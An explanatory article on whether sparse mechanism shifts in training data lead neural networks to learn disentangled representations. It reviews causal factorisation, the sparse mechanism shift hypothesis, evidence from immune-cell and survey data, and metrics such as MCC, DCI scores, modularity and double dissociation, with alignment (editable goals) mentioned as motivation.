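# Do sparse mechanism shifts in training data produce disentangled internal representations?

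## What a sparse mechanism shift is, and what is being asked

A sparse mechanism shift is a change in data that alters only a few of the processes generating the data. The idea comes from causal machine learning, a branch of AI research that tries to learn cause and effect rather than only correlations. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesized in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that a small change in the world usually leaves most of its underlying processes unchanged.

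The hypothesis is about data, but much of the interest in it concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set automatically during training. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network, and it is usually hard to tell which part does what. If the processes that generate the data change one at a time, the network may end up with one part per process. If the network has anything like a goal, the goal may also get its own part, which an engineer could find and change without damaging the rest. That would be very useful for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduced a team's research on the closely related question of what leads learned systems to become modular, with parts that work mostly independently.

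### Factors, pixels and representations

A simple example is a set of computer-rendered pictures, each showing a single object on a plain floor under one lamp. Only the object's colour, its position and the lighting (the direction the lamp points) vary from picture to picture. These three underlying variables, which generate the data, are called factors.

The network receives only pixels, not the factors behind them. The function that turns factors into pixels is called the mixing function, and almost every pixel depends on several factors at once. Swinging the lamp changes only one factor but alters most of the picture. A dark red patch may be a dark red object in good light or a bright red one in shadow.

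Researchers use pictures much like this one because they know the true factors and can check how a network represents them. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) describes rendered scenes determined by ten numbers: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, two for the colours of the object and ground, and two for the position and colour of a spotlight. Each picture is 224 pixels square with three colour channels, so the mixing function turns those ten numbers into about 150,000. In the similar scenes of *CITRIS* (2022), only the combined reflected light is visible, so the spotlight's apparent colour depends on the colours of the object and background, and its actual colour can't be read from any single pixel.

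A network passes the picture through a series of layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, its activity. That list is the network's internal representation of the picture at that layer. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines a representation as a (measurable) function from the space of inputs to some other space. This definition doesn't require the numbers to mean anything, so every network has representations. They are disentangled only if colour, position and lighting each have their own part, either a single neuron or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the layer's activity that may involve many neurons.

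### Splitting a distribution by its causes

The factors have causes too. A mechanism is the process that sets one variable given its direct causes. If the variables are X_1 to X_n, and PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, then the mechanism for X_i is P(X_i | PA_i), the probability of each value of X_i once its causes have taken theirs. Provided that causes never run in a circle and that no hidden variable influences two or more of the listed ones, the probability of the whole set is the product of the mechanisms:

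P(X_1, ..., X_n) = ∏ P(X_i | PA_i), with i running from 1 to n

This is the causal factorisation. In the picture, suppose a motor turns the lamp towards the object, wherever it is. Colour and position then have no causes within the scene, lighting is caused by position, and the factorisation is P(colour) × P(position) × P(lighting | position).

The same distribution can also be split in other ways, such as P(colour) × P(lighting) × P(position | lighting), even though the lamp does not move the object. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) calls such a split entangled. It describes one fixed dataset correctly, but becomes a problem when the process that generates the data changes.

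Their illustration, which also appears in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude (A) affects average temperature (T), with the air cooling by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres, according to *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014). The two countries have stations at different heights, so P(A) differs between them, but P(T | A) reflects physics and should be much the same in both. The causal factorisation P(A) × P(T | A) therefore has a factor, P(T | A), that carries over from one country to the other, whereas neither factor of the entangled factorisation P(T) × P(A | T) does.

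As an invented example, suppose every station is either high or low and either cold or warm, and that in both countries 80% of high stations and 20% of low ones are cold. Half the Swiss stations are high, but only a fifth of the Austrian ones are. Then 50% of Swiss stations are cold against 32% of Austrian ones, so P(T) differs. A cold station has an 80% chance of being high in Switzerland but only a 50% chance in Austria, so P(A | T) differs as well. Only the share of high stations differs between the countries, yet both terms of the entangled factorisation change. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, proved that for two causally linked variables, a change in either causal mechanism changes both terms of the entangled factorisation, barring coincidences in which effects exactly cancel. A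 learner who sees one term change under one factorisation and both change under the other can therefore tell cause from effect.

We can tell which of altitude and temperature causes the other without the theorem. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Lifting a city into the air by magic would change its temperature, but turning on the heating in every house would not change its altitude.

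In the weather records used in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, all the mountains are in the south, so latitude is correlated with both altitude and temperature. Altitude's effect is strong enough to be visible anyway. But P(T | A) would surely differ between the Alps and Norway unless latitude were included as a variable. Whether a given mechanism has changed therefore depends partly on which variables the model includes. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of hidden common causes is a strong assumption, and most of the theory relies on some version of it.

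### The two principles

Behind the altitude example lies the independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle, which holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform one another. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen separate its two parts:

- **Influence.** Changing one mechanism does not change the others. Moving every Austrian weather station uphill has no effect on how air cools with height.
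- **Information.** Knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another. A complete list of station altitudes gives no clue to the rate of cooling.

This claim is about the independence of mechanisms, and the variables themselves can be strongly dependent, as altitude and temperature are. In the picture with the motorised lamp, position and lighting are almost perfectly correlated, yet someone could rewire the motor without touching the objects or move the objects without touching the motor. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that machine learning researchers have sometimes loosely equated disentanglement with statistical independence. A method that required statistically independent variables would get the lamp scene wrong, because two of its true factors, position and lighting, are dependent.

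According to the sparse mechanism shift (SMS) hypothesis, as stated in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorisation, and so should "usually" not affect all its terms at once. The hypothesis covers only small changes, without defining "small", and it describes a tendency. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen later called it a principle, but still introduced it with "we hypothesize".

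The hypothesis is hedged because it does not follow from the ICM principle. If mechanisms do not influence each other, changing one does not change the others. But ten mechanisms could still change in the same week for unrelated reasons, or one outside event could change them all. The ICM principle makes sparse shifts possible, but how common they are is an empirical question.

Stating the hypothesis mathematically requires interpreting "usually". Perry and colleagues require that at least one mechanism, but not all of them, change between environments. Taken literally, this is weak, because a shift that altered 99 mechanisms out of 100 would pass, though their abstract speaks of a small number and their method works better when fewer change. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which deals with social survey data, gives each mechanism its own probability of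 changing in a new population and starts from the assumption that this probability is low on average. A shift that alters every mechanism is then unlikely but possible, which seems closer to what the original sentence meant.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains that if a model's parts match the mechanisms, only the affected parts need adapting after a sparse shift, whereas a model divided differently may need retraining throughout. This is a reason to want a model whose parts match the mechanisms, but it does not show that training will produce one.

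### How shifts reach a network in training

An environment is a setting in which all the mechanisms stay fixed. For example, several photographic studios might produce the lamp pictures. The first uses mostly red objects, the second uses mostly blue ones, and the third uses the same objects as the first but has a faulty motor that points the lamp too far to the left. Each studio is an environment, and the differences between them are shifts. Theorists generally also assume that the camera is the same everywhere, so a studio with a different lens would violate the assumption. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) makes it the main assumption that all environments share one mixing function (the camera) and only the mechanisms behind it vary.

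What a network can get out of these shifts depends on how they reach it.

**Labelled environments.** The learner knows which studio each picture came from, though usually not what distinguishes the studios. Much of the theory uses this setting. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), for instance, assumes several datasets that differ because of interventions on the underlying variables, and the learner isn't told which variables were targeted. Labels let the learner compare environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a network learning to recognise cows, where 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that grass is not part of being a cow.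 Whether a shift looks sparse also depends on which environments are compared. If three further studios each differ from the first in a single mechanism, and each in a different one, then comparing any one of them with the first shows a sparse shift, but across all four every mechanism has changed somewhere. Perry and colleagues therefore compare environments two at a time.

**Pooled data.** The pictures from all the studios are shuffled together and the studio labels are removed. Most machine learning uses data this way. Arjovsky and colleagues write that "shuffling the data is something that we do, not something that Nature does". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers carefully mixed the writers together and so discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020) raises the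 same problem for datasets merged from several sites or annotators.

Language models are the important case. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, observe that these models process text from every source as equivalent samples. They put the web address of the source in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the average test score of an ordinarily trained one while using a third less data. Scrambled addresses also worked, so they concluded that the label's main role is to group documents by source, which makes it effectively an environment label. Text without labels still carries traces of its source, since an encyclopaedia article is easy to recognise as one, but the gain suggests that the models were not making full use of those traces.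 There is also a little evidence about internal representations. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a document's topic was easier to predict from the representations of models trained with source labels, and that detailed labels did modestly better than coarse ones. This does not show that the topic has its own separate part of the representation, as disentanglement would require.

**A task that changes over time.** The pictures may stay the same while the question about them changes. For example, the network may first have to answer whether the object is red *and* on the left, and later whether it is red *or* on the left. If we treat the correct answer as a variable caused by colour and position, this is a sparse shift, because only the mechanism for the answer has changed. The order of training takes the place of a label, because the network has to adjust after every switch. When the task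 changes repeatedly but keeps the same subtasks, as in this example, the setup is called modularly varying goals.

### The argument in six premises

The hope that sparse shifts will yield a network with an editable goal depends on a series of claims, any of which could fail even if the earlier ones held. Three claims in the middle of the series need to be kept separate: that the factors can be recovered in principle, that a specially designed method can recover them, and that ordinary training does recover them. Ordinary training here means gradient descent (repeatedly making small adjustments to the network's values to reduce its errors) on a task or prediction, with nothing added to encourage separation. A theorem establishes only the first claim, and success with a special method does not establish the third.

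1. **Real changes are sparse.** When the data shift, only a few mechanisms have changed. This is the SMS hypothesis, applied to the data that networks actually train on.
2. **Sparse changes fix the factors.** Given enough such shifts, only one set of factors fits the data, up to harmless differences such as their order and scale. The factors are then identifiable.
3. **Training finds them.** The network comes to compute the true factors, and does not settle for some shortcut that predicts equally well. For the networks people actually use, this has to hold of ordinary training.
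4. **The network holds them separately.** Each factor has its own neuron or its own subspace. A network could contain all the information about colour and position and still have the two hopelessly mixed.
5. **A goal is one of them.** This is a larger step than it looks. Colour, position and lighting are facts about the scene, while a goal concerns what the network does about the scene. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true of the factors behind the data and leave it open whether the network has a goal in any one place.
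6. **Separate parts can be edited separately.** Changing the part that holds the goal changes the goal and leaves the rest of the network's abilities alone, even though later layers may combine that part with many others.

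## Whether changes in real data are sparse

Whether a change looks sparse depends on whether we count mechanisms or pixels. Moving the lamp in the rendered pictures changes one mechanism but most of the pixels. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls a shift sparse when it affects only some dimensions of the input, such as a new background behind an unchanged object. By that definition, a photographer's move from a beach to a forest may count as sparse, since only the background pixels change, even though the ground, the plants and the weather are all different.

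Even a learner who measures the right variables can miscount how many mechanisms changed, because a change to one mechanism can also affect variables downstream. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) models experiments that each change the mechanism of a single gene, and notes that this may change the average activity of many genes downstream. Suppose gene 1 drives gene 2, which drives gene 3. Switching off gene 1 changes all three averages, but gene 2 still responds to gene 1 as before, and gene 3 to gene 2. Only one mechanism has changed, but a learner who had the causal directions backwards would count three.

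### Counting changed mechanisms

Perry and colleagues use this difference in counts to work out what causes what. They start with several candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The Mechanism Shift Score of a graph G is the number of its conditional distributions that change, added up over all variables and all pairs of environments:

MSS(G) = Σ_j Σ_{e<e'} 1[ P^e(X_j | PA_j^G) ≠ P^{e'}(X_j | PA_j^G) ]

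Here e and e' are two environments, PA_j^G is the set of direct causes of X_j in G, and 1[...] equals 1 if the two distributions differ and 0 if they don't. The graph with the lowest score is the best candidate.

In the invented weather station example, Switzerland and Austria differ only in their share of high stations. A third environment could be the same Swiss stations in a warmer decade, when the share of high stations that are cold falls from 80% to 60%, and the share of low stations that are cold falls from 20% to 10%. Then 35% of all stations are cold, compared with 50% in the original Switzerland and 32% in Austria. The chance that a cold station is high is 86%, compared with 80% and 50%. These are the two terms of the backwards graph, and both differ between every pair of environments.

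| Environments compared | Changes if altitude causes temperature | Changes if temperature causes altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Austria | 1 | 2 |
| Switzerland and warmer Switzerland | 1 | 2 |
| Austria and warmer Switzerland | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The correct graph does better, with 4 changed mechanisms against 6 for the other graph. The whole difference comes from the two comparisons in which one mechanism did not change. Between Austria and the warmer Switzerland, both mechanisms differ and the graphs tie.

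*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* names the two kinds of sparse shift in this example. Under *cause variability*, only the distribution of the cause changes, as between Switzerland and Austria. Under *mechanism variability*, only the effect's response to the cause changes, as in the warmer decade. (The second name is slightly confusing, since the distribution of the cause is a mechanism too.) The paper's example of cause variability is lung cancer, where lifestyles differ between cities but the disease develops in the same way everywhere. Its example of mechanism variability is two cities with similar populations and different local taxes. These are illustrations and are easy to doubt, since cities with different lifestyles may well have different screening programmes, which would change how often doctors record a cancer.

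### What happens as shifts become denser

Perry and colleagues proved that the true graph never scores higher than a rival. Barring exact cancellations, a change in a true mechanism shows up no matter which other variables a graph lists as causes, and a wrong graph can only add more changes. The true graph is sure to score lower than a rival if some pair of environments differs in one mechanism but not in a neighbouring one that the rival gets wrong.

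How likely this is depends on how often mechanisms change. Take the simple case in which every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments, independently of the others. Let M be the number of graphs that a single dataset cannot tell apart, and n the number of environments. The probability that the score fails to single out the true graph is then at most

M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

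The term ρ(1 − ρ) is largest when ρ is one half and falls to zero when ρ is zero or one. With two candidate graphs, the bound falls below 5% with 26 environments if mechanisms change half the time, and with 80 if they change nine times in ten.

Given enough environments, the theorem holds even if most mechanisms change most of the time, so it doesn't require shifts to be sparse in the everyday sense. The assumption that mechanisms change *independently* matters more. If altitude and its effect on temperature always changed together, however rarely, the two graphs would tie in every comparison, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

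The simulations agree with the bound. Perry's team generated random graphs over six variables, with five environments and half the mechanisms shifting in each, and assumed a perfect test for whether a distribution had changed. As they added environments, pairwise comparison recovered the whole graph, while analyzing the pooled data ended up no better than analyzing a single dataset. The advantage of pairwise comparison shrank when shifts were very sparse or very dense.

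In a two-variable simulation with 500 samples per environment, the statistical tests were too weak to detect changes in how the effect responded to its cause. A shift in both mechanisms therefore looked sparse, and the method could still find the correct causal direction.

Another method can work when shifts are dense. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* builds on an earlier theorem for two variables, in which the cause and the response both vary, independently of each other. It proves that variation in just one of them is enough to tell cause from effect. In simulations with 100 to 500 environments and only two samples from each, the method identified the cause correctly almost every time, whether one or both varied. Because it tests for patterns of statistical independence instead of counting changes, it can succeed where the Mechanism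 Shift Score would tie. However, these results cover only two variables and rely on hundreds of environments.

### Counts from real data

The clearest count of changed mechanisms comes from a much-studied dataset on human immune cells. It covers 11 proteins and related molecules under nine experimental conditions, with roughly 700 to 900 cells in each. From these data, Perry and colleagues recovered most of the arrows in the published network, and their best graph had about 8.9 changed mechanisms per pair of conditions.

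That is about four in five, which satisfies their loose formal definition, though they concede that it is "relatively high". Laboratory experiments should be close to the best case for sparsity, since the experimenters choose what to disturb. But protein networks contain feedback loops, which the method rules out, and a violated assumption can inflate the count.

The changes in these data don't look independent either. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) reports three pairs of molecules whose mechanisms tended to shift together, which fits what biologists know about the pairs' shared regulation.

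Social data show a similar result. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* fitted a model with three hidden variables (economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism) to 85,851 responses to the World Values Survey, treating each country as an environment. The model's prior set the expected share of mechanisms that shift in a given country at only 10%, but the fitted model showed only "mild sparsity", though many of the shifts were small. The paper had already narrowed the hypothesis to shifts with non-negligible effects, because no test can detect arbitrarily small shifts in a finite dataset.

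Shifts are hard to count because a model that allows more of them tends to fit better. The same team simulated 12 environments, each with at most one changed mechanism. A version of the model that let every mechanism shift in every environment fitted these data better than the sparse version, but was worse at recovering how the hidden variables produced the measurements. In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025), choosing a model by fit alone sometimes produced more mechanisms than had generated the data, and a penalty on complexity favoured fewer. Some of the sparsity that a method reports in real data may therefore come from the penalty. The survey model found only a little sparsity, even though it was designed to favour sparse shifts.

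Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue instead that real shifts may be dense, arising from many small random changes in a population and its surroundings, and they develop statistical tools for that case. A few large changes on top of many tiny ones would fit both the sparse and dense views.

### One event, many changed mechanisms

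Small random changes at least leave the mechanisms independent. It is worse for the hypothesis when a single event moves many of them together.

A recession may change how much people spend at a given income, how often they move house and how often they see a doctor. If nobody records the state of the economy, these look like three separate changes. Nanavati and colleagues proved, for a broad class of models, that when a hidden common cause shifts, the observed mechanisms of all its direct effects change, apart from coincidences. Medical data have the same problem. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) says that researchers should often expect both the choice of treatment and its outcome to change between environments. An unmeasured trait that affects how well the treatment works may be enough to change the outcome.

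**Selection.** Suppose an archive keeps only the cold readings from the Swiss stations. The share of readings from high stations rises from 50% to 80%, and every reading is cold whatever the altitude. The distribution of altitudes and the effect of altitude on temperature both seem to have changed, yet no station has moved and the air cools with height just as before. Changing the rule for keeping data alters the observed mechanisms of everything upstream of that rule. A stricter quality filter on web pages, for example, could alter their mix of topics, length and style at once.

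Nanavati and colleagues use these patterns to distinguish a hidden common cause, which disturbs only its direct effects, from selection, which disturbs everything upstream. They kept only the immune cells with the highest levels of one protein, then deleted that protein from the data. Their method correctly identified selection and found six of the eight upstream molecules. But it assumes that the underlying shifts are sparse and independent, which they admit "will not always hold in practice".

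A drug meant to block one protein may have off-target effects. If it also binds to two other proteins, it changes three mechanisms directly. Even when the data are complete and unfiltered, the raw measurements may look much like those from a precise drug whose effects spread downstream. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check whether each protein still depends on its own causes in the same way.

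When a physicist takes over a newspaper column from a sports reporter, the topics change, and so do the tone used for a given topic and the vocabulary used for a given topic and tone. If topic, tone and vocabulary are the variables, every mechanism has shifted. This kind of change probably matters most for language models, because text from different sources usually differs in many such ways at once.

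### Choosing different variables

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these examples use the wrong variables. If the variables include the state of the economy, the archive's rule, the dose of the drug or the identity of the author, each event becomes a change in one mechanism. In the last case, physicists still write the way physicists do, and only who is writing has changed. Coarser variables can also reduce the number of changes. If tone and vocabulary are merged into "style", a change in both counts as one change.

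Perry and colleagues make a version of this argument by imagining causal models arranged by level of detail. No mechanism shifts at the level of microscopic physical laws, while all of them shift in a very simplified model because it omits so many causes. They suggest that at some level in between, only a few shifts are large enough to notice.

This is plausible, but the hypothesis becomes impossible to refute if its defenders may add variables after seeing the data, because they can then describe any shift as sparse. For any collection of datasets, however different, they can add a variable called "environment" with an arrow to every other variable. Every difference between the datasets is then a change in that one variable. Perry and colleagues use a variable like this for bookkeeping, but say that it need not be a real cause.

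The hypothesis is testable only if researchers name the variables and set a minimum size for a change before they start counting changes. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* shows that the smallest change a test can reliably detect, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ), is inversely proportional to the number of samples. With a hundred times more data, a change a hundred times smaller may become detectable. Without a threshold, a shift that looks sparse in a small dataset may therefore look dense in a large one.

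When an engineer edits a network, the intended edit determines which variables need to be separate. Changing a model's tone without changing its choice of topics requires the network to represent tone and topic separately. If only the author changes in the training data, the change is sparse when "author" is treated as a variable, and the data may encourage the network to represent authorship. Such data do much less to encourage it to separate tone from topic, since the two always change together.

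## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

Researchers have several ways of testing whether a representation is disentangled, and the same network can pass one test and fail another.

### Two factors in two neurons

Suppose that one layer of a network has only two neurons and holds only two factors of the rendered pictures, colour (c) and position (p). Colour runs from blue to red and position from left to right. Both average zero, both have a variance of 1, and they are independent. In the tidiest arrangement, neuron 1 would hold colour and neuron 2 would hold position. Rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees gives:

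neuron 1 = (c + p) / √2

neuron 2 = (p − c) / √2

The two neurons have activities of 1.41 and 0 for a red object on the right (c = 1, p = 1), and 0 and −1.41 for a red object on the left (c = 1, p = −1). Neither neuron is specialised, because each has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both factors.

The layer still contains all the information about colour and position. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and dividing by √2 gives colour exactly, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives position. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of neurons fitted to predict a factor, therefore predict both perfectly. If we plot one neuron against the other, colour varies along one diagonal direction and position along the perpendicular one.

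Setting neuron 1 to zero makes both readings wrong. The colour reading becomes (c − p)/2 and the position reading becomes (p − c)/2. If we instead replace each neuron's activity with the average of the two, we remove the colour direction. The colour reading is then always zero, and the position reading is still correct.

### Six senses of the word

| Sense | Requirement | Does the rotated layer meet it? |
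|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read each factor | Yes |
| Own neurons | Each factor has neurons that carry nothing else | No |
| Own orthogonal subspace | Each factor has its own axes after a rotation | Yes |
| Own subspace after a linear map | As above, but the axes may also slant and stretch | Yes |
| Clustered wiring | Connections run mostly within groups of neurons | No |
| Separate functions | Removing one part harms one function only | Yes for directions, no for neurons |

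A small change to the example shows why a rotation is sometimes not enough. Suppose neuron 1 equals c + 0.71p and neuron 2 equals 0.71p. Neuron 2 is pure position, but the axis perpendicular to it is neuron 1, which mixes colour and position. If we rotate the axes until one is pure colour, the other becomes mixed, so no rotation makes both pure. A general linear map can, because its axes need not be perpendicular. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives colour, and neuron 2 divided by 0.71 gives position.

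This freedom makes the linear sense easy to satisfy. If linear probes can decode two factors, and neither probe is a rescaled copy of the other, some invertible linear map puts their outputs on separate axes. Finding a subspace this way therefore shows little more than that the factors are decodable, unless someone also tests the effect of removing it.

### Matching learned variables to factors

The commonest score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers pair each true factor with a different learned variable, choose the pairing with the strongest correlations overall, and average their sizes:

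MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|

Here z_1 to z_d are the factors, the ẑ are the learned variables, and π runs over the possible pairings. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this use of MCC to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, and contrasts MCC with R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe explains. MCC tests whether the learned variables match the factors apart from their order, while R² tests only whether they match after a linear map. The rotated layer scores 0.71 on MCC and a perfect 1 on R².

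Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers from this field and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on the DCI scores described below. They also built artificial representations of known quality and found that MCC can rate a representation too high or too low.

**Correlated factors.** If both learned variables hold the sum c + p, neither colour nor position can be recovered from them. Yet when the factors are uncorrelated, MCC is again 0.71, the same as for the rotated layer, which lost no information. If the factors have a correlation of ρ, the score for this pair is √((1 + ρ)/2), which reaches 0.95 when ρ is 0.8. This is a problem for research on sparse shifts because the ICM principle allows factors to be strongly correlated, as position and lighting are in the scene with the motorised lamp.

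A representation that perfectly encodes one factor out of ten and omits the other nine still scores 1, because the average covers only the matched pairs.

**Factors spread over several variables.** A network might store the direction of the lamp as a sine and a cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. In tests, MCC fell from about 0.85 when codes used two variables per factor to about 0.65 when they used ten, although every factor could still be recovered.

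With enough learned variables relative to samples, some will match a factor by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. A layer of a language model may have 4,096 neurons, so a few hundred test sentences are far too few. Joshi and colleagues recommend always scoring a random representation of the same size for comparison.

### Four scores from one probe

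In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) split the question into separate scores. They train a probe to predict the factors and measure how much each neuron contributes to each prediction. Let R_ij be neuron i's share of the total contribution to predicting factor j, so the shares for each factor add up to 1.

- **Disentanglement (D)** is high if each neuron matters for only one factor. For neuron i it is D_i = 1 − H(P_i), where P_i describes how the neuron's importance divides among the factors. H is the entropy, a measure of spread, scaled so that an even split gives 1. The overall score is an average that gives important neurons more weight.
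- **Completeness (C)** is high if each factor depends on only one neuron. The formula is the same, but applied to how a factor's importance divides among the neurons.
- **Informativeness (I)** is 1 minus the error of the best probe.
- **Explicitness (E)** is high if a simple probe is good enough. The researchers plot the probe's error against its complexity and measure the area between this curve and the lowest error. If the simplest probe already does as well as any other, the area is zero and E is 1.

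(The S in the name stands for size, the number of factors divided by the number of learned variables.)

In the rotated layer, each neuron matters equally for colour and position, so D and C are both 0, the lowest possible score, while I and E are both 1. Even milder mixing lowers D sharply. A neuron with 90% of its importance in colour and 10% in position scores only 0.53.

The scores are more useful together than alone. Eastwood and colleagues proved that if D, C and I are all 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many neurons as factors, the neurons are the factors, except for their order and sign. If only I and E are 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the representation matches the factors up to an invertible linear map.

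But D and C depend heavily on the probe. In tests on about a million photographs of a robot arm, the raw pixels scored a D of 0.22 with a neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). A β-VAE, a network trained with a penalty meant to encourage separation, scored 0.46 with the neural network and 0.39 with the random forest. So the choice of probe determines whether the β-VAE ranks above the raw pixels.

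D also tends to rise in wide layers. Joshi and colleagues found that the score of a thoroughly mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned variables grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. They warn that this could mislead people who study language models. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses the first four scores on such models.

A low D may do no harm. Eastwood's team compared 30 representations on 14 new tasks, using linear probes. Performance correlated with explicitness at 0.96 and much more weakly with D and C. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of neurons, so it can undo a rotation as easily as a probe can.

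### Clusters in the wiring

A different tradition ignores the factors and looks for groups of parts with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Its usual score is the graph measure Q, which also appears in research on modularly varying goals:

Q = Σ_k (e_k − a_k²)

For each cluster k, e_k is the share of total connection strength inside the cluster, and a_k is the share of all connection ends that belong to it. If connection ends were paired at random, e_k would average a_k². Researchers search for the clustering that maximizes Q.

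We can draw the two factors and two neurons of the example as four points. In the tidy arrangement, colour connects only to neuron 1 and position only to neuron 2. This gives two clusters, each with half the connections, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. After the rotation, both factors connect to both neurons with equal strength, and no clustering does better than Q = 0. The two directions are as separate as before, but Q doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from connections to whole neurons.

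High values can also mislead. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 249 small networks to classify handwritten digits and computed Q from how similarly the neurons behave instead of from their wiring. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, raised Q more than any other technique they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. It raised Q because it turned neurons into near-copies of one another. A group of near-copies is mathematically a cluster, but it need not have a function of its own.

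They also clustered the neurons by which inputs affect them and, separately, by how they affect the output. The two sets of clusters had little in common. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a factor they found from the inputs alone, because the neurons that respond to colour may not be the ones that later layers use for colour.

### Removing one part at a time

Neuroscientists have long had a stricter test, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms only one ability and damage to another part harms only the other. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied it to artificial networks at three levels, testing whether a function has its own neurons, its own subspace after a rotation, or its own subspace after a general linear map. Each level includes the previous one as a special case.

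Their method looks for a matrix that re-expresses a layer's activity as three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. In networks that perform tasks, the search tries to make block A sufficient for task A and block B sufficient for task B. The researchers then run the network on new trials while setting one block to zero at every time step, and calculate the double dissociation index:

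DDI = max( min(s_A, s_B) − max(k_A, k_B), 0 )

s_A is the loss of accuracy on task A when block A is missing, and k_A is the collateral loss on task A when block B is missing. The other two terms are defined the same way for task B. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two collateral losses.

One experiment used ten recurrent networks, which carry their activity forward from one moment to the next. Each network saw noisy motion and colour signals together, and a cue told it which to judge. After a general linear map, the average results were:

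| Intervention | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Remove the motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Remove the colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remove the residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the worse side effect is 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37, because guessing would give 50% on these two-way choices. Neither individual neurons nor rotations gave an index much above zero, whatever the size of the blocks. Removing the residual lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points (last row), so the blocks don't contain everything the tasks need.

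These networks also show that information can be decoded from a representation even when the network does not need it there. For both motion and colour, a standard method found a single direction from which a linear readout explained about three quarters of the variance, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Most of the measures above would count this as good separation. But when Saha and colleagues removed either direction, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

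### Eleven tasks in one network

In the main experiment, recurrent networks of 256 neurons learned 11 neuroscience tasks, and every network reached at least 95% accuracy on every task. Some networks used the softplus function, which keeps a neuron's activity positive with no upper limit, and others used tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Earlier work had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

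The headline comparison is between two tasks with no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. In softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much during one task as during the other. In tanh networks only 30% did. The double dissociation index came out as follows:

| Network | By neuron | After a rotation | After a linear map |
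|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A researcher who looked only at neurons would conclude that the tanh networks have no separate parts. Even searching for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised their score only to 0.08. The rotation reveals parts that run across the neurons, as in the two-neuron example, though less cleanly. A random guess at the direction would be correct about one time in five, so a removal that reduced each task to guessing and did no other damage would score at least 0.75. The softplus networks score close to 0.75, and the tanh networks score well below it.

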